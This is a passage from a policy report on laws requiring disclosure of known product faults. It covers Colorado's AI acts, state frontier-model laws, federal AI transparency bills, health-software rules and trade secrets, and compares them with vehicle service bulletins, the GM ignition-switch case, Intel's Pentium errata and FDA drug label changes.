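The new act does not require a public statement or notice to the attorney general. It allows a developer to announce changes in public release notes, as long as the developer also tells each deployer directly that the notes are out. A developer that wants to write only one document can therefore publish its notices and still comply, while one that prefers a customer portal can use that instead.

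The act neither prohibits a deployer from passing on a limitation nor gives it the right to, so the contract between the two companies will usually decide whether it can. A deployer must tell consumers that it uses such a tool and, if the decision goes against them, must explain within 30 days how the tool was involved and how to ask for more information. On request, they can learn the tool's name, its version number and who developed it. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the lender used version 3.2 of a scoring product, but not that the developer had warned the lender about errors with applicants who have two jobs. If there were a public register of known failures, the applicant could use the version number to look up those errors.

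The act would not cover the fee chatbot. It excludes tools that only give people information in ordinary language, as long as nobody markets or configures them for important decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. It also doesn't cover a company whose general-purpose model is used in a lending tool without the company's actual knowledge. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

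Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Polis had doubts from the start, warning when he signed the 2024 act that it would create a "complex compliance regime". Industry strongly opposed it. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block the act, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it in the meantime. In May 2026 xAI was still signalling that it would seek an injunction, which could delay the new act as well. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, also describes the old requirements as burdensome.

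Some business groups and some of their critics supported the replacement, while others on each side asked for amendments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), a record of a Senate committee hearing, lists the ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group, and the Colorado Technology Association as supporters. Consumer Reports, the Data & Society Research Institute and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments.

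The objections Davis Wright Tremaine reports concern the cost and complexity of the whole scheme, which also included a duty of care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments. They are not evidence that telling the attorney general about a fault, or posting a statement on a website, would have done harm. The 2024 act never took effect, so there is no experience of either requirement. The legislature dropped the public parts of the act along with its most expensive ones.

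### State laws on frontier models

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful ones, to publish some information. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, came first. Its central document, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, is a "frontier AI framework" in which large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the model's intended uses and any general restrictions, and large developers must add a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk.

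California law already requires developers to publish restrictions on a model's use, which are one kind of usage caveat and a small part of what they tell customers. A developer might report that customers may not use its model to make medical diagnoses, but would not have to add that the model confuses two common drug names.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. If the misread fee table cost each of 1,500 clients $200, the total would be $300,000, less than a three-thousandth of the damage threshold. Misreading a table is also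 not a listed kind of incident.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports stay confidential, but from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

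New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles California's law but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois has followed with a similar law. All of these laws could expose a developer that hid evidence of a dangerous ability, which may well matter more than any number of wrong fees. But they would not have revealed either Copilot fault described earlier, and they do not cover what developers tell their business customers.

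### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to disclose known failures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive their customers, and product liability law may require manufacturers to warn of dangers. Both usually apply after something has gone wrong. On 16 September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders. The groups called the companies' recent promises of transparency a step forward but "ultimately only voluntary", and asked for binding federal standards.

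The most relevant proposal is H.R. 8094, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*. Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced it in March with Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Sara Jacobs. It would give the FTC a year to write disclosure rules for large models. The rules would have to cover, among other things, a model's "foreseen limitations or risks", its version and release date, an overview of past edits, and how the company monitors and responds to adverse incidents. They would also have to cover the model's test performance and the precautions for risky questions, including those about health and loans.

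The word "foreseen" poorly fits a fault that a developer discovers three months after release. However, the rules are to apply throughout a model's life, so the FTC could require developers to disclose new limitations as they confirm them. It could also set a deadline, which the bill does not.

The bill also does not guarantee that limitations would become public. The FTC would decide what information developers must submit to it and which parts they must publish. The public information would appear on the developer's site in a form consumers can understand and on a central FTC site in machine-readable form. If the FTC included limitations and required prompt updates, the central site would be close to a register of known failures. If it required only one general paragraph per model, the result would add little to a system card, which the bill lets the FTC accept as compliance.

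The bill would cover models with more than 10 million users a month, counting those who reach them through another company's product. It would also cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to matters such as security, public health or consumer protection. Fully open-source models would be exempt. A covered company that builds its model or service on another covered model would have to link to the original developer's disclosures. This would help end users, who often don't know which model a product runs on. It would not help the bank's client, because the FTC has no authority over banks. The bill would extend the FTC's authority to non-profits and telephone companies, but not to banks.

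Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports several reactions to the bill. TechNet, an industry group, said its members support federal transparency rules but did not endorse this bill. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, thought companies might be wary of leaving the details to an agency whose critics call it politicised. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, argued that the bill had more to do with creating grounds for lawsuits than with transparency. A public list of limitations would be useful to a claimant's lawyer. The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce, and it does not seem to have advanced since.

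Senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, both Democrats, and Katie Britt and James Lankford, both Republicans, announced a transparency bill on 24 September 2026. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the bill would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The four senators had written to AI companies in December 2025. In the extract that Senator Britt's office published, they compared system cards to nutrition labels and told companies to keep monitoring their models and "publicly disclose new developments as they relate to security and user safety". That request goes beyond a report at release. If a bill made it law, developers would have to publish some of the failures they now describe only in private notices, though a wrong fee might not count as "user safety". The senators' bill had not become law by early December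 2026.

A larger package could supersede both bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation in September 2026 that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, it could override the Colorado act and the frontier laws before some of them take effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories of its letter want Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed.

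### Predictive tools in hospitals

American health regulation already requires some AI developers to make private disclosures to customers under standard headings. Since January 2025, the federal rules for certified health-records software have covered the predictive tools supplied with it, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The developer must give the hospital's users 31 "source attributes" for each tool, including its purpose, the patients it is meant for, how the developer tested it and how well it performed. One group of attributes, on "cautioned out-of-scope use", covers known risks, inappropriate settings and known limitations.

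If a sepsis tool often misses the condition in children, for example, a doctor should be able to find that out in the software. The developer has to keep the descriptions complete, up to date and in plain language. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, so the large suppliers get certified. The rule has gaps where a hospital adds a tool from another company, because the supplier of the records software may not have the information.

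Patients do not receive the attributes. Developers only have to publish a summary of how they manage their tools' risks, and it need not mention any particular weakness. But hospitals can speak more freely than most business customers. Federal law bars developers of certified health software from restricting most communication about the software's security, its usability and customers' experience of using it. A hospital that found the sepsis tool unreliable could generally say so in public, even if its contract prohibited doing so.

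In December 2025 the federal office responsible for the rule proposed withdrawing the source attributes as part of a package to cut the costs of regulation. Withdrawal would remove the main American rule requiring developers to tell customers about a predictive tool's known limitations, at about the time Colorado's narrower and vaguer version takes effect. It would also spare developers from writing and maintaining 31 descriptions for each tool, which busy doctors may never open.

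### Trade secrets

Nearly all of these laws protect trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Developers can therefore argue that they should discuss failures only with customers who have agreed to keep them confidential.

The argument has some merit, because a full account of a failure may reveal how a model works. If the letter to the bank explained that errors begin at about 50 rows because the developer compresses long inputs to save computing power, a competitor who read it would learn about the method and roughly where it starts to fail. Testing is also expensive, and a rival that could read the results would avoid paying for the same mistakes. American courts have sometimes treated knowledge of what does not work as a trade secret. A developer can also be franker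 with an audience it trusts. It might tell the bank's engineers the suspected cause, the fixes that failed and the date of the next attempt, details its lawyers would probably cut from a public notice.

But a developer can describe what a model does wrong without revealing how it built the model. The useful part of the bank's letter is that a certain version takes a figure from the wrong row in about one in 200 answers when reading a long table, and that ordinary software should look up the fees instead. None of this requires knowing the training data, the model's design or the reason for the fault. Beyer made a similar distinction when he told Bloomberg Government that he did not want companies "giving away their secret sauce" but that the public could have some insight into how they train and test models.

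Developers also can't easily keep a failure secret when anyone with access to the model can observe it. A rival can buy the same access as the bank and run the same tables through the model. It could easily confirm that the fault exists, though establishing the exact error rate would take some effort. When OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, it publicly described a fault and a remedy without explaining how it had trained the models.

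Legislators seem to have accepted that developers can disclose a model's limitations without revealing trade secrets. The Colorado General Assembly requires developers to disclose known limitations in a manner that protects trade secrets. Under the EU's documentation form, developers give integrators a general description of the model, but give the main steps of training and the reasons for design choices only to regulators who ask.

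The line is less clear when describing the conditions for a failure would reveal how the service works. If errors occur only when the service switches a request to a smaller, cheaper model, a precise warning reveals the switching to competitors. A developer could then publish the symptom and the workaround but leave out the trigger, which would make it harder for readers to know whether they are affected. California lets developers redact trade secrets from their published documents but makes them describe and justify what they remove. H.R. 8094 would also require a reason for each redaction. It would allow redactions for security, public safety and compliance with federal law, with no separate ground for trade secrets. However, the FTC's own statute bars the agency from publishing trade secrets it obtains.

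EU law protects "confidential business information" as well as trade secrets, and a developer might try to use this broader term to withhold a failure that is merely embarrassing. The trade-secret argument supports withholding causes, design details and perhaps full test results. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a failure exists, the version it affects or the advice that customers receive. The case for keeping jailbreaks private is a separate one, based on security.

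### The laws compared

| Law or bill | What developers must disclose | Who receives it | How fast | Can the recipient pass it on? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(b), with the code of practice | Capabilities and limitations; no specific item for known failures | Integrators; the AI Office on request | Kept up to date; integrators' questions answered within 14 days under the code | Subject to confidentiality rules | In force; the code is voluntary |
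| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Limitations; how the developer manages discrimination risks; discovered discrimination | Deployers; the public; the attorney general and deployers, respectively | 90 days for discovered discrimination | Public statement only | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Known limitations, risks and circumstances to avoid | Deployers | Changes "within a reasonable time" | Left to the contract | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
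| State frontier-model laws | Catastrophic-risk frameworks and, in California, reports at release; serious incidents | The public; state authorities for incidents | Incidents within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Published documents, yes; California's incident reports are confidential | California in force; New York from 1 January 2027 |
| H.R. 8094 | Foreseen limitations or risks, among other items | The FTC, which would decide what the public sees | For the FTC to set | Yes, once published | In committee |
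| US health-software rule | Known limitations, cautioned uses and test results of predictive tools | Hospital users | Kept up to date | Mostly yes | Withdrawal proposed in December 2025 |

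## Vehicle service bulletins and processor errata

American vehicle law already comes close to requiring publication. When a carmaker writes to its dealers about a defect, it must send a copy to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which must post it on a public website. Much like the bank in the earlier example, the dealer is between the company that knows about a fault and the person the fault may hurt. Chipmakers also publish lists of faults, but no law made them start. Intel began after it kept quiet about a fault in 1994 and paid heavily for it.

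### What carmakers have to hand over

Most of these documents are technical service bulletins, in which a carmaker tells repair shops about a known fault and how to deal with it. Typical subjects are unreliable window switches and leaky hoses, according to Insurance Journal (2014). Once a carmaker determines that a defect makes a vehicle unsafe, it must issue a recall, which means notifying NHTSA within five business days, writing to every owner and repairing the vehicles free of charge. A bulletin carries none of these obligations, so the owner generally has to notice the problem, bring the car in and ask about it.

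Federal law has required carmakers to send NHTSA copies of their service bulletins since 1974. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and records*, covers every communication to dealers, rental companies, owners or purchasers about a defect or a breach of a federal safety standard. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notices, bulletins, customer satisfaction campaigns, consumer advisories, and other communications* limits the requirement to communications sent to more than one recipient. Emails, warranty extensions and notices of repair campaigns that fall short of a recall all count.

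The rule also covers a parts supplier's notice to several carmakers, as NHTSA (2016) pointed out in guidance to the industry. Such a notice is the closest equivalent in vehicle law to an AI developer writing to its integrators. However, the rule does not require a company to write anything, and because it requires copies, it presumably does not cover a phone call to a dealer.

The carmaker must send the document to NHTSA within five working days after the end of the month in which it was issued. Bulletins sent on 2 March and 31 March are therefore both due around 7 April. Documents about a recall are due five days after they first go out. The statute sets no deadline for NHTSA to post any of them.

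Each submission must come with an index that gives the make, model and model year of the affected vehicles and a concise summary. NHTSA's template has seven columns, with a separate row for each combination of make, model and year, and allows up to 2,000 characters for the summary. NHTSA recommends that the summary identify the defect and its effect, and does not accept a label such as "service bulletin number 123". The agency must put the index online in a searchable format. In 2016, a carmaker that failed to supply an index risked a fine of up to $21,000 a day for each violation, up to a total of $105 million for a related series of violations.

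The rule applies to any defect, "whether or not such defect is safety-related". NHTSA explained in 1975 that the regulator, not the manufacturer, makes the final decision on whether a defect affects safety. If carmakers sent in only the bulletins they considered safety-related, NHTSA would never see the ones they had misjudged. In 1978, some companies and other commenters asked NHTSA to limit the rule to safety defects, and it refused. The statute supports this reading, since several of its other provisions refer to defects related to safety and this one refers simply to a defect. NHTSA can also use a bulletin against the company that wrote it, because another section of the U.S. Code says the regulator can reach an initial decision that a vehicle has a safety defect by examining these communications.

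### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars because their ignition switches turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and disabled the airbags. GM had been telling its dealers about part of the problem for nine years.

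GM's first notice to dealers about the ignition switch dates from 28 February 2005. According to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), an investigation that GM commissioned, the notice explained that drivers could switch off the ignition by accident because the switch had low resistance to turning, and it mentioned a possible "stall". GM asked dealers to advise customers to take unessential items off their key chains, but it did not send the notice to owners.

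GM followed this with a formal bulletin, which most accounts date to December 2005, although a GM chronology among the documents published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) gives 28 November. This one went to NHTSA as well as to dealers, and GM had removed the word "stall". CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) quotes Valukas's explanation, which came from the quality manager who drafted the bulletin. GM generally avoided "stall" in bulletins because it was a "hot" word that suggested a safety problem, and so a recall. Others at GM confirmed that they had worried about drawing NHTSA's attention. GM issued an updated bulletin in October 2006. The GM chronology shows that it had approved a stiffer switch that April without changing the part number, so a mechanic could not have told the old part from the new one by its label.

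Owners heard about the problem mainly if they took the car to a dealer, who could fit an insert that stopped the keys from swinging so much. Over the nine years, dealers made 474 of these repairs, about one for every 3,000 of the 1.4 million affected American vehicles. Most customers didn't know about the problem and kept buying the cars. Sales topped 200,000 in each of 2005, 2006 and 2007, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

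By September 2015, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths, according to the Justice Department (2015). The fund set up to compensate victims finished its work that December with a total of 124 deaths and 275 injuries, CNNMoney (2015) reported. Its death count is the one most people cite, and it is based on claims that the fund's administrator accepted for payment. GM was still facing lawsuits when it gave its lower figure. The company agreed to forfeit $900 million. In the agreement attached to the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Verified Complaint* (2015), it admitted that it had failed to disclose a potentially lethal defect to its regulator and the public, and had misled consumers about the safety of the cars.

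In the Center for Auto Safety's *In Response to CAS Lawsuit, NHTSA Announces Plan to Comply With Law* (2016), Clarence Ditlow, who ran the consumer group, argued that disclosing the two 2005 documents could have saved lives and led to an earlier discovery of the defect. There is good evidence both for and against the view that publishing the notices would have exposed the defect sooner.

The evidence against him is that NHTSA had a bulletin and still missed the defect. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) found that one of GM's bulletins entered NHTSA's main defects database in February 2007. The bulletin described the key turning by accident and the loss of electrical systems but did not mention stalling, and GM had filed it under "Steering". NHTSA's investigators later told a House committee that they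 had not known about the bulletin until after the recall, according to HeraldNet's *House panel*, even though a crash report written for NHTSA referred to it. NHTSA also had plenty of complaints. In June 2005 one Cobalt owner sent it a copy of her letter to GM, in which she said her car had switched off three times on the road and wrote, "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one." The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) concludes that NHTSA had ample information to identify a potential defect as early as 2007.

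The evidence for his position comes from a crash in Wisconsin. On 24 October 2006 a Cobalt left a straight, dry road and hit two trees. Its airbags did not inflate, and two teenage passengers died. State troopers searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignitions switching off while driving. They also obtained a printout of GM's bulletin to dealers, according to The Daily Beast's *The Cops Who Found Out the Truth About GM's Deadly Cars* (2014). Their report, dated 14 February 2007, linked the ignition switch to the airbag failure. Automotive Fleet's summary of the House committee's report says the trooper drew this conclusion after reading the bulletin. It took these outsiders less than four months to find a connection that GM's engineers failed to understand for years.

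Their report then reached GM and NHTSA, but neither acted on it. Two NHTSA employees reviewed it in 2007 without noting the connection. *U.S. regulators failed to spot deadly GM defects that others saw* (Edwards, Beech and Plume, 2014) describes a second team, from Indiana University, that examined the same crash for NHTSA and reported that contact with the key could shut off a Cobalt's engine. NHTSA considered the findings inconclusive.

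Publication would probably have shortened the delay, mainly by giving the documents to people with a reason to pursue the matter, such as bereaved families, their lawyers and journalists. It is impossible to say by how much. The February 2005 notice, which plainly mentioned a stall, would have been the most useful to them, but none of the documents connected the switch with the airbags. GM might also have written that notice more cautiously if it had expected the public to read it. Later that year, it was already choosing its words with NHTSA in mind. According to NHTSA staff, some other carmakers' field reports also used "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire".

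Carmakers also had a financial reason to be cautious about recalls. Allan Kam, a former NHTSA enforcement lawyer, told Insurance Journal that a full recall could cost as much as $1 billion, including the resulting lawsuits. The maximum fine for recalling too late was then $35 million.

### Getting the bulletins online

For most of its history, the rule produced an archive that the public could not easily read. NHTSA posted bulletins about recalls and defect investigations. For many others, it posted a summary and supplied a paper copy on request, and for some it posted nothing. Copyright was part of the reason. Carmakers sold their repair instructions through commercial publishers, and some of them claimed that NHTSA could not legally post whole bulletins on a free website.

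In a 2012 transport law known as MAP-21, Congress ordered NHTSA to post every communication covered by the rule and carmakers to supply the index. Both duties took effect on 1 October 2012, but in March 2016 NHTSA acknowledged that no manufacturer had submitted a compliant index, though some had sent incomplete ones. NHTSA had not met its own duty either, and had not yet told carmakers in detail what an acceptable index should look like.

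The Center for Auto Safety sued the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent body, over this. Public Citizen, which represented the Center, writes in *Center for Auto Safety v. Foxx* that the complaint prompted NHTSA to announce in March 2016 that it would post everything. NHTSA also reasoned in the announcement that Congress could not have ordered it to publish each communication while leaving carmakers free to sue it for copyright infringement. It added that carmakers, who were selling these documents, did not treat them as confidential.

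Carmakers had to resubmit, with an index, the documents they had sent since October 2012, except those about recalls, which NHTSA had already indexed and posted. The Center for Auto Safety agreed to pause its lawsuit while NHTSA built a more automated system, and dropped the suit once more than 50,000 communications were online. The statutory duty to publish worked in practice only after a lawsuit and, later, a spreadsheet template.

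### Volume and readers

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025) estimates that the agency receives about 17,615 of these communications a year, 29% fewer than its previous estimate of 24,884. The figure counts what carmakers submit, and NHTSA does not say how many separate documents it posts. The agency estimates that collecting, indexing and submitting each communication takes about five minutes, or $4.45 in wages, for an industry total of about $78,000 a year. The cost is low because carmakers have already written the bulletins for their dealers. The cost estimate excludes lawyers' time spent on the wording and any lawsuits that follow.

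A rule that covers everything can produce a long list of minor faults that hides a serious one, but this is a bigger problem for some readers than for others. An owner can search by make, model and year and see only the bulletins for one car. It is harder for people looking for a pattern across all cars, above all NHTSA's own staff. In 2015 its eight specialist screeners could consult bulletins along with many other sources. Three told the Inspector General that they relied mainly on consumer complaints, and four that they used other data only occasionally. They had a lot else to read, and one colleague gave about 330 new complaints a day their first look, often within seconds.

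Limiting the rule to safety defects would shorten the list, but it would also have excluded the most important bulletin, because GM did not consider the ignition switch a safety problem when it wrote to its dealers. Sorting by subject is better in principle, but it works only if the labels are right, and someone browsing for electrical faults would not have looked under "Steering". NHTSA had similar trouble with the field reports that carmakers also had to file. Its regulations gave 24 broad codes for vehicles that could have over 15,000 components, and staff said that a faulty airbag part inside a seat could go under airbags, seats or electrical systems.

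Software should handle large volumes of documents better than people do, but only if it can read the files. Starting in 2012, GM submitted most of its documents in a newer Microsoft Word format that NHTSA's screening program could not read. The Inspector General later identified 13 field reports on Cobalt airbags from the following months that may have concerned the ignition switch. NHTSA staff had looked at one of them before the recall, and did not notice the format problem until after it.

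NHTSA does not appear to publish figures on how many people read the bulletins. The likely readers are independent mechanics, owners with a puzzling fault, lawyers and safety groups. A few members of the public read this kind of material closely. Eric Hein, who has petitioned NHTSA about cars sliding under trailers, noticed that one trailer manufacturer was missing from a related public database of safety reports. NHTSA confirmed that the company had failed to file several quarters of required data.

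No published study seems to have measured whether posting bulletins leads to earlier recalls or more repairs. Ditlow estimated that a bulletin gets 10% or fewer of the affected vehicles repaired, against about 70% for a recall. His figures come from his own organisation's research and compare bulletins with recalls, rather than secret bulletins with public ones. They suggest that posting a document online is a poor substitute for writing to the people affected. A researcher could learn more by studying the years around 2016, when tens of thousands of bulletins went online, to see whether owners began to cite them in complaints and whether recalls followed the first bulletins sooner.

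### The Pentium division flaw

Chipmakers call the known faults in their chips errata. In the early 1990s Intel shared its lists of errata with computer manufacturers and other business customers who had signed confidentiality agreements. People who bought the finished computers did not see the lists.

In the summer of 1994, Intel's engineers found a fault in the Pentium, the company's newest processor. The chip divided numbers by looking up successive digits of the answer in a built-in table, and five entries that should have held the value 2 held zero. Most divisions never used those entries, but dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 did, and gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel calculated that the fault would affect about one in nine billion random divisions. It corrected the design for later chips and kept selling the existing ones without a public warning.

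Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found the fault independently while adding the reciprocals of prime numbers. He spent months ruling out errors in his own program and in other parts of the computer, and reported the fault to Intel on 24 October. Six days later he emailed other people to ask whether their machines did the same. His message spread online, the trade press reported the fault in early November, and by the end of the month it was national news. Anyone with a Pentium could confirm the fault in a minute by typing a single division into a spreadsheet, because the chip got that division wrong every time.

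Intel at first offered replacements only to users who could show that their work needed the accuracy. It argued that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years. IBM estimated that some users would encounter one every 24 days, and on 12 December it stopped shipping its Pentium computers. IBM had a competing processor to promote, but the estimates differed mostly because IBM assumed that people performed many more divisions a day, on numbers more likely to trigger the fault. Users needed to know these assumptions to make sense of either estimate.

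On 20 December Intel apologised and offered a new chip to anyone who asked. It took a charge of $475 million to cover replacements and unsold stock. Few individual owners accepted the offer, which suggests that many cared less about the fault than about Intel deciding for them whether it mattered. If Intel had listed the fault publicly that summer, with the odds of an error and an example, the entry might have passed as a routine technical note. It might equally have started the same argument four months earlier, when there were fewer Pentiums to replace.

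Intel began publishing its errata in 1995, in regularly revised documents called specification updates. Each entry describes the problem, its implications and any workaround. A table shows which versions of the chip have the fault and whether Intel plans to fix it. Intel has no plans to fix many of the faults. AMD and Arm publish similar lists. The companies have practical reasons to keep publishing. Operating system programmers need the workarounds, and there are too many of these programmers for confidentiality agreements to be convenient.

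Intel's errata lists are more precise about versions than a vehicle bulletin, but they can be vague about causes. An entry may contain only a warning that a "complex" set of internal conditions can lead to unpredictable behaviour, which gives a programmer little help in avoiding it. Intel also decides what to include and when. A statute required the vehicle bulletins to be published, so the Center for Auto Safety could sue when they were not, but a programmer who suspects that Intel has omitted a fault has no comparable law to rely on.

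## Drug labels and medical device reports

Doctors and patients can read the same account of an American prescription drug's known risks in the drug's label. In US law, the label is a long document on how to use the drug, not just the sticker on the bottle. The manufacturer writes it, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and anyone can read the current version online. The doctor stands between the manufacturer and the patient, much as the bank in the earlier example stands between the AI company and the bank's client. American courts usually let a drugmaker meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor (the "learned-intermediary doctrine"), but the drugmaker gives that warning in a public document. The FDA also regulates medical devices, but for about twenty years it let device manufacturers file millions of reports that the public could not see.

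### How a new risk reaches a label

Trials before approval typically involve a few thousand people, so a rare side effect may become apparent only when millions take the drug. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires a manufacturer to revise the label once there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" between the drug and a clinically significant hazard, even without definite proof that the drug is the cause. For the most serious risks, the FDA can require a boxed warning, often called a black-box warning.

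Most label changes need the FDA's approval first, which could delay an urgent warning. The current rule, eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, makes an exception when a manufacturer has newly acquired information that justifies adding or strengthening a warning. The manufacturer can start using the new wording as soon as the FDA receives it, and the agency reviews it afterwards. The exception does not cover the "Highlights", a summary at the top of the label, so the part busy doctors are most likely to read is slower to change.

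The FDA (2008) amended the rule to make clear that a manufacturer using this route needs both new information and sufficient evidence of a causal link. Public Citizen had objected to the proposal, arguing that the standard for when a company must warn should not also limit when it may warn, because doctors and patients would then lose some early warnings. The same problem would arise with AI models, so a duty to publish known failures should still leave developers free to publish suspected ones.

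Until 2007 the FDA could ask for a label change but had limited power to require one, according to FDA's *Guidance for Industry on Safety Labeling Changes* (2012). The agency and Merck spent more than a year negotiating how the label of the painkiller Vioxx should describe its heart risks, and the new label appeared only in April 2002. A 2007 law allowed the FDA to order changes, and FDA's draft guidance *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025) sets out the timetable. The agency sends the manufacturer its proposed wording, and the manufacturer has 30 days to submit a revised label or explain why it disagrees. Any discussion normally lasts up to 30 more days, and the FDA acts within 15 days after it ends. If the two sides still disagree, the agency can order the change. The manufacturer then has 15 days to comply or five days to appeal.

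The FDA posts every order and the new labels of brand-name drugs, but it treats its first letter about a single product as confidential commercial information and does not post it. A patient may therefore spend two or three months taking a drug whose label the agency has already decided to change.

Manufacturers also write to prescribers about serious new risks, often at the FDA's request. These "Dear Health Care Provider" letters are the closest thing in drug regulation to a developer's private notice. But the FDA posts many of them online, and the label usually changes too, so a patient who never sees the letter can still find the warning.

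The FDA keeps a public record of label changes too. FDA's *Drug Safety-related Labeling Changes (SrLC) Database Overview* describes a database of changes since January 2016, which people can search by drug or date. It leaves out generic drugs, vaccines and medicines sold without a prescription. The agency used to post changes once a month, but RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that it now aims to post them close to the day of approval. The intended readers include companies that feed the changes into the software doctors use, so doctors can benefit from the database without opening it. The label itself must list recent major changes near the top for at least a year, with the month and year of each, which lets a doctor who already knows the drug see what is new without rereading the whole document.

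### Semaglutide and sudden loss of sight

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, is one of the GLP-1 drugs used for diabetes and weight loss. In July 2024, a study of patients at one academic centre linked it to NAION, a rare condition that causes sudden, painless and sometimes permanent loss of vision in one eye. Among patients with diabetes, those on semaglutide developed NAION at about four times the rate of those on other drugs, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026). The estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 11 times, and all the patients had already been referred to eye specialists.

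The FDA then made its suspicion public. Its quarterly list of possible problems, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* (2025), included NAION for the whole class of drugs and noted that as of 6 March 2025 the agency was "evaluating the need for regulatory action". This was about 20 months before it decided on a warning. A duty to publish known failures would not require an AI developer to disclose anything so early.

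European regulators moved faster. The European Medicines Agency opened a review in January 2025 (EMA, 2025). In June, EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) put the risk at up to one in 10,000 people taking semaglutide. The EU's product information changed on 30 September 2025 (Danish Medicines Agency, *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect*, 2025). The British regulator followed on 5 February 2026 with a single notice containing its advice for both professionals and patients (MHRA, 2026).

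The FDA announced on 9 November 2026 that it was requiring a warning for every GLP-1 drug. The announcement came 28 months after the first study and more than 13 months after the European change. FDA's *MedWatch Alert* (2026) addresses both patients and doctors. If the agency sent its letters that day, the manufacturers have until 9 December to respond, and the FDA should act by about 23 January 2027 if there are no extensions.

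Rare harms are hard to measure, which explains some of the delay. The FDA combined 126 trials with 134,253 patients and found 15 probable cases, ten in people taking GLP-1 drugs and five in people taking a placebo. Pharmacy Times reports rates of 6.4 cases per 100,000 person-years with the drugs and 3.8 without, or roughly one extra case for every 38,000 people treated for a year. In a separate study of health records, the risk with GLP-1 drugs was 43% higher than with one other type of diabetes drug but not clearly higher than with another. The FDA required the warning even though it called the risk "potential."

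The agency can also take a warning off a label. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts from the GLP-1 labels that had one. HCPLive (2026) reports that the agency's analysis of 91 placebo-controlled trials had found no increase in risk. A register of AI failures would also need a way to remove entries, or it would fill up with faults that no longer occur.

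### Whether anyone acts on a warning

The label system gets information to the public, but people may ignore it. Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies, published between 1990 and 2010, of FDA alerts, letters to prescribers and boxed warnings. Gaffney's *Study* (2012) quotes their conclusion that some had an "immediate, strong impact" while many had a delayed effect or none. When the FDA advised doctors to monitor patients more closely, doctors tended to prescribe less of the drug, and monitoring rose only slightly and briefly. *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a US government summary of the review, notes that when a warning concerned one group of patients, prescribing often also fell modestly among patients who were not at risk.

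Even these mixed results may be too favourable. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* points out that many studies only compare prescribing before and after a warning. If prescribing was already falling, a decline that would have happened anyway looks like an effect of the warning. Studies that allow for the earlier trend tend to find smaller or more mixed effects.

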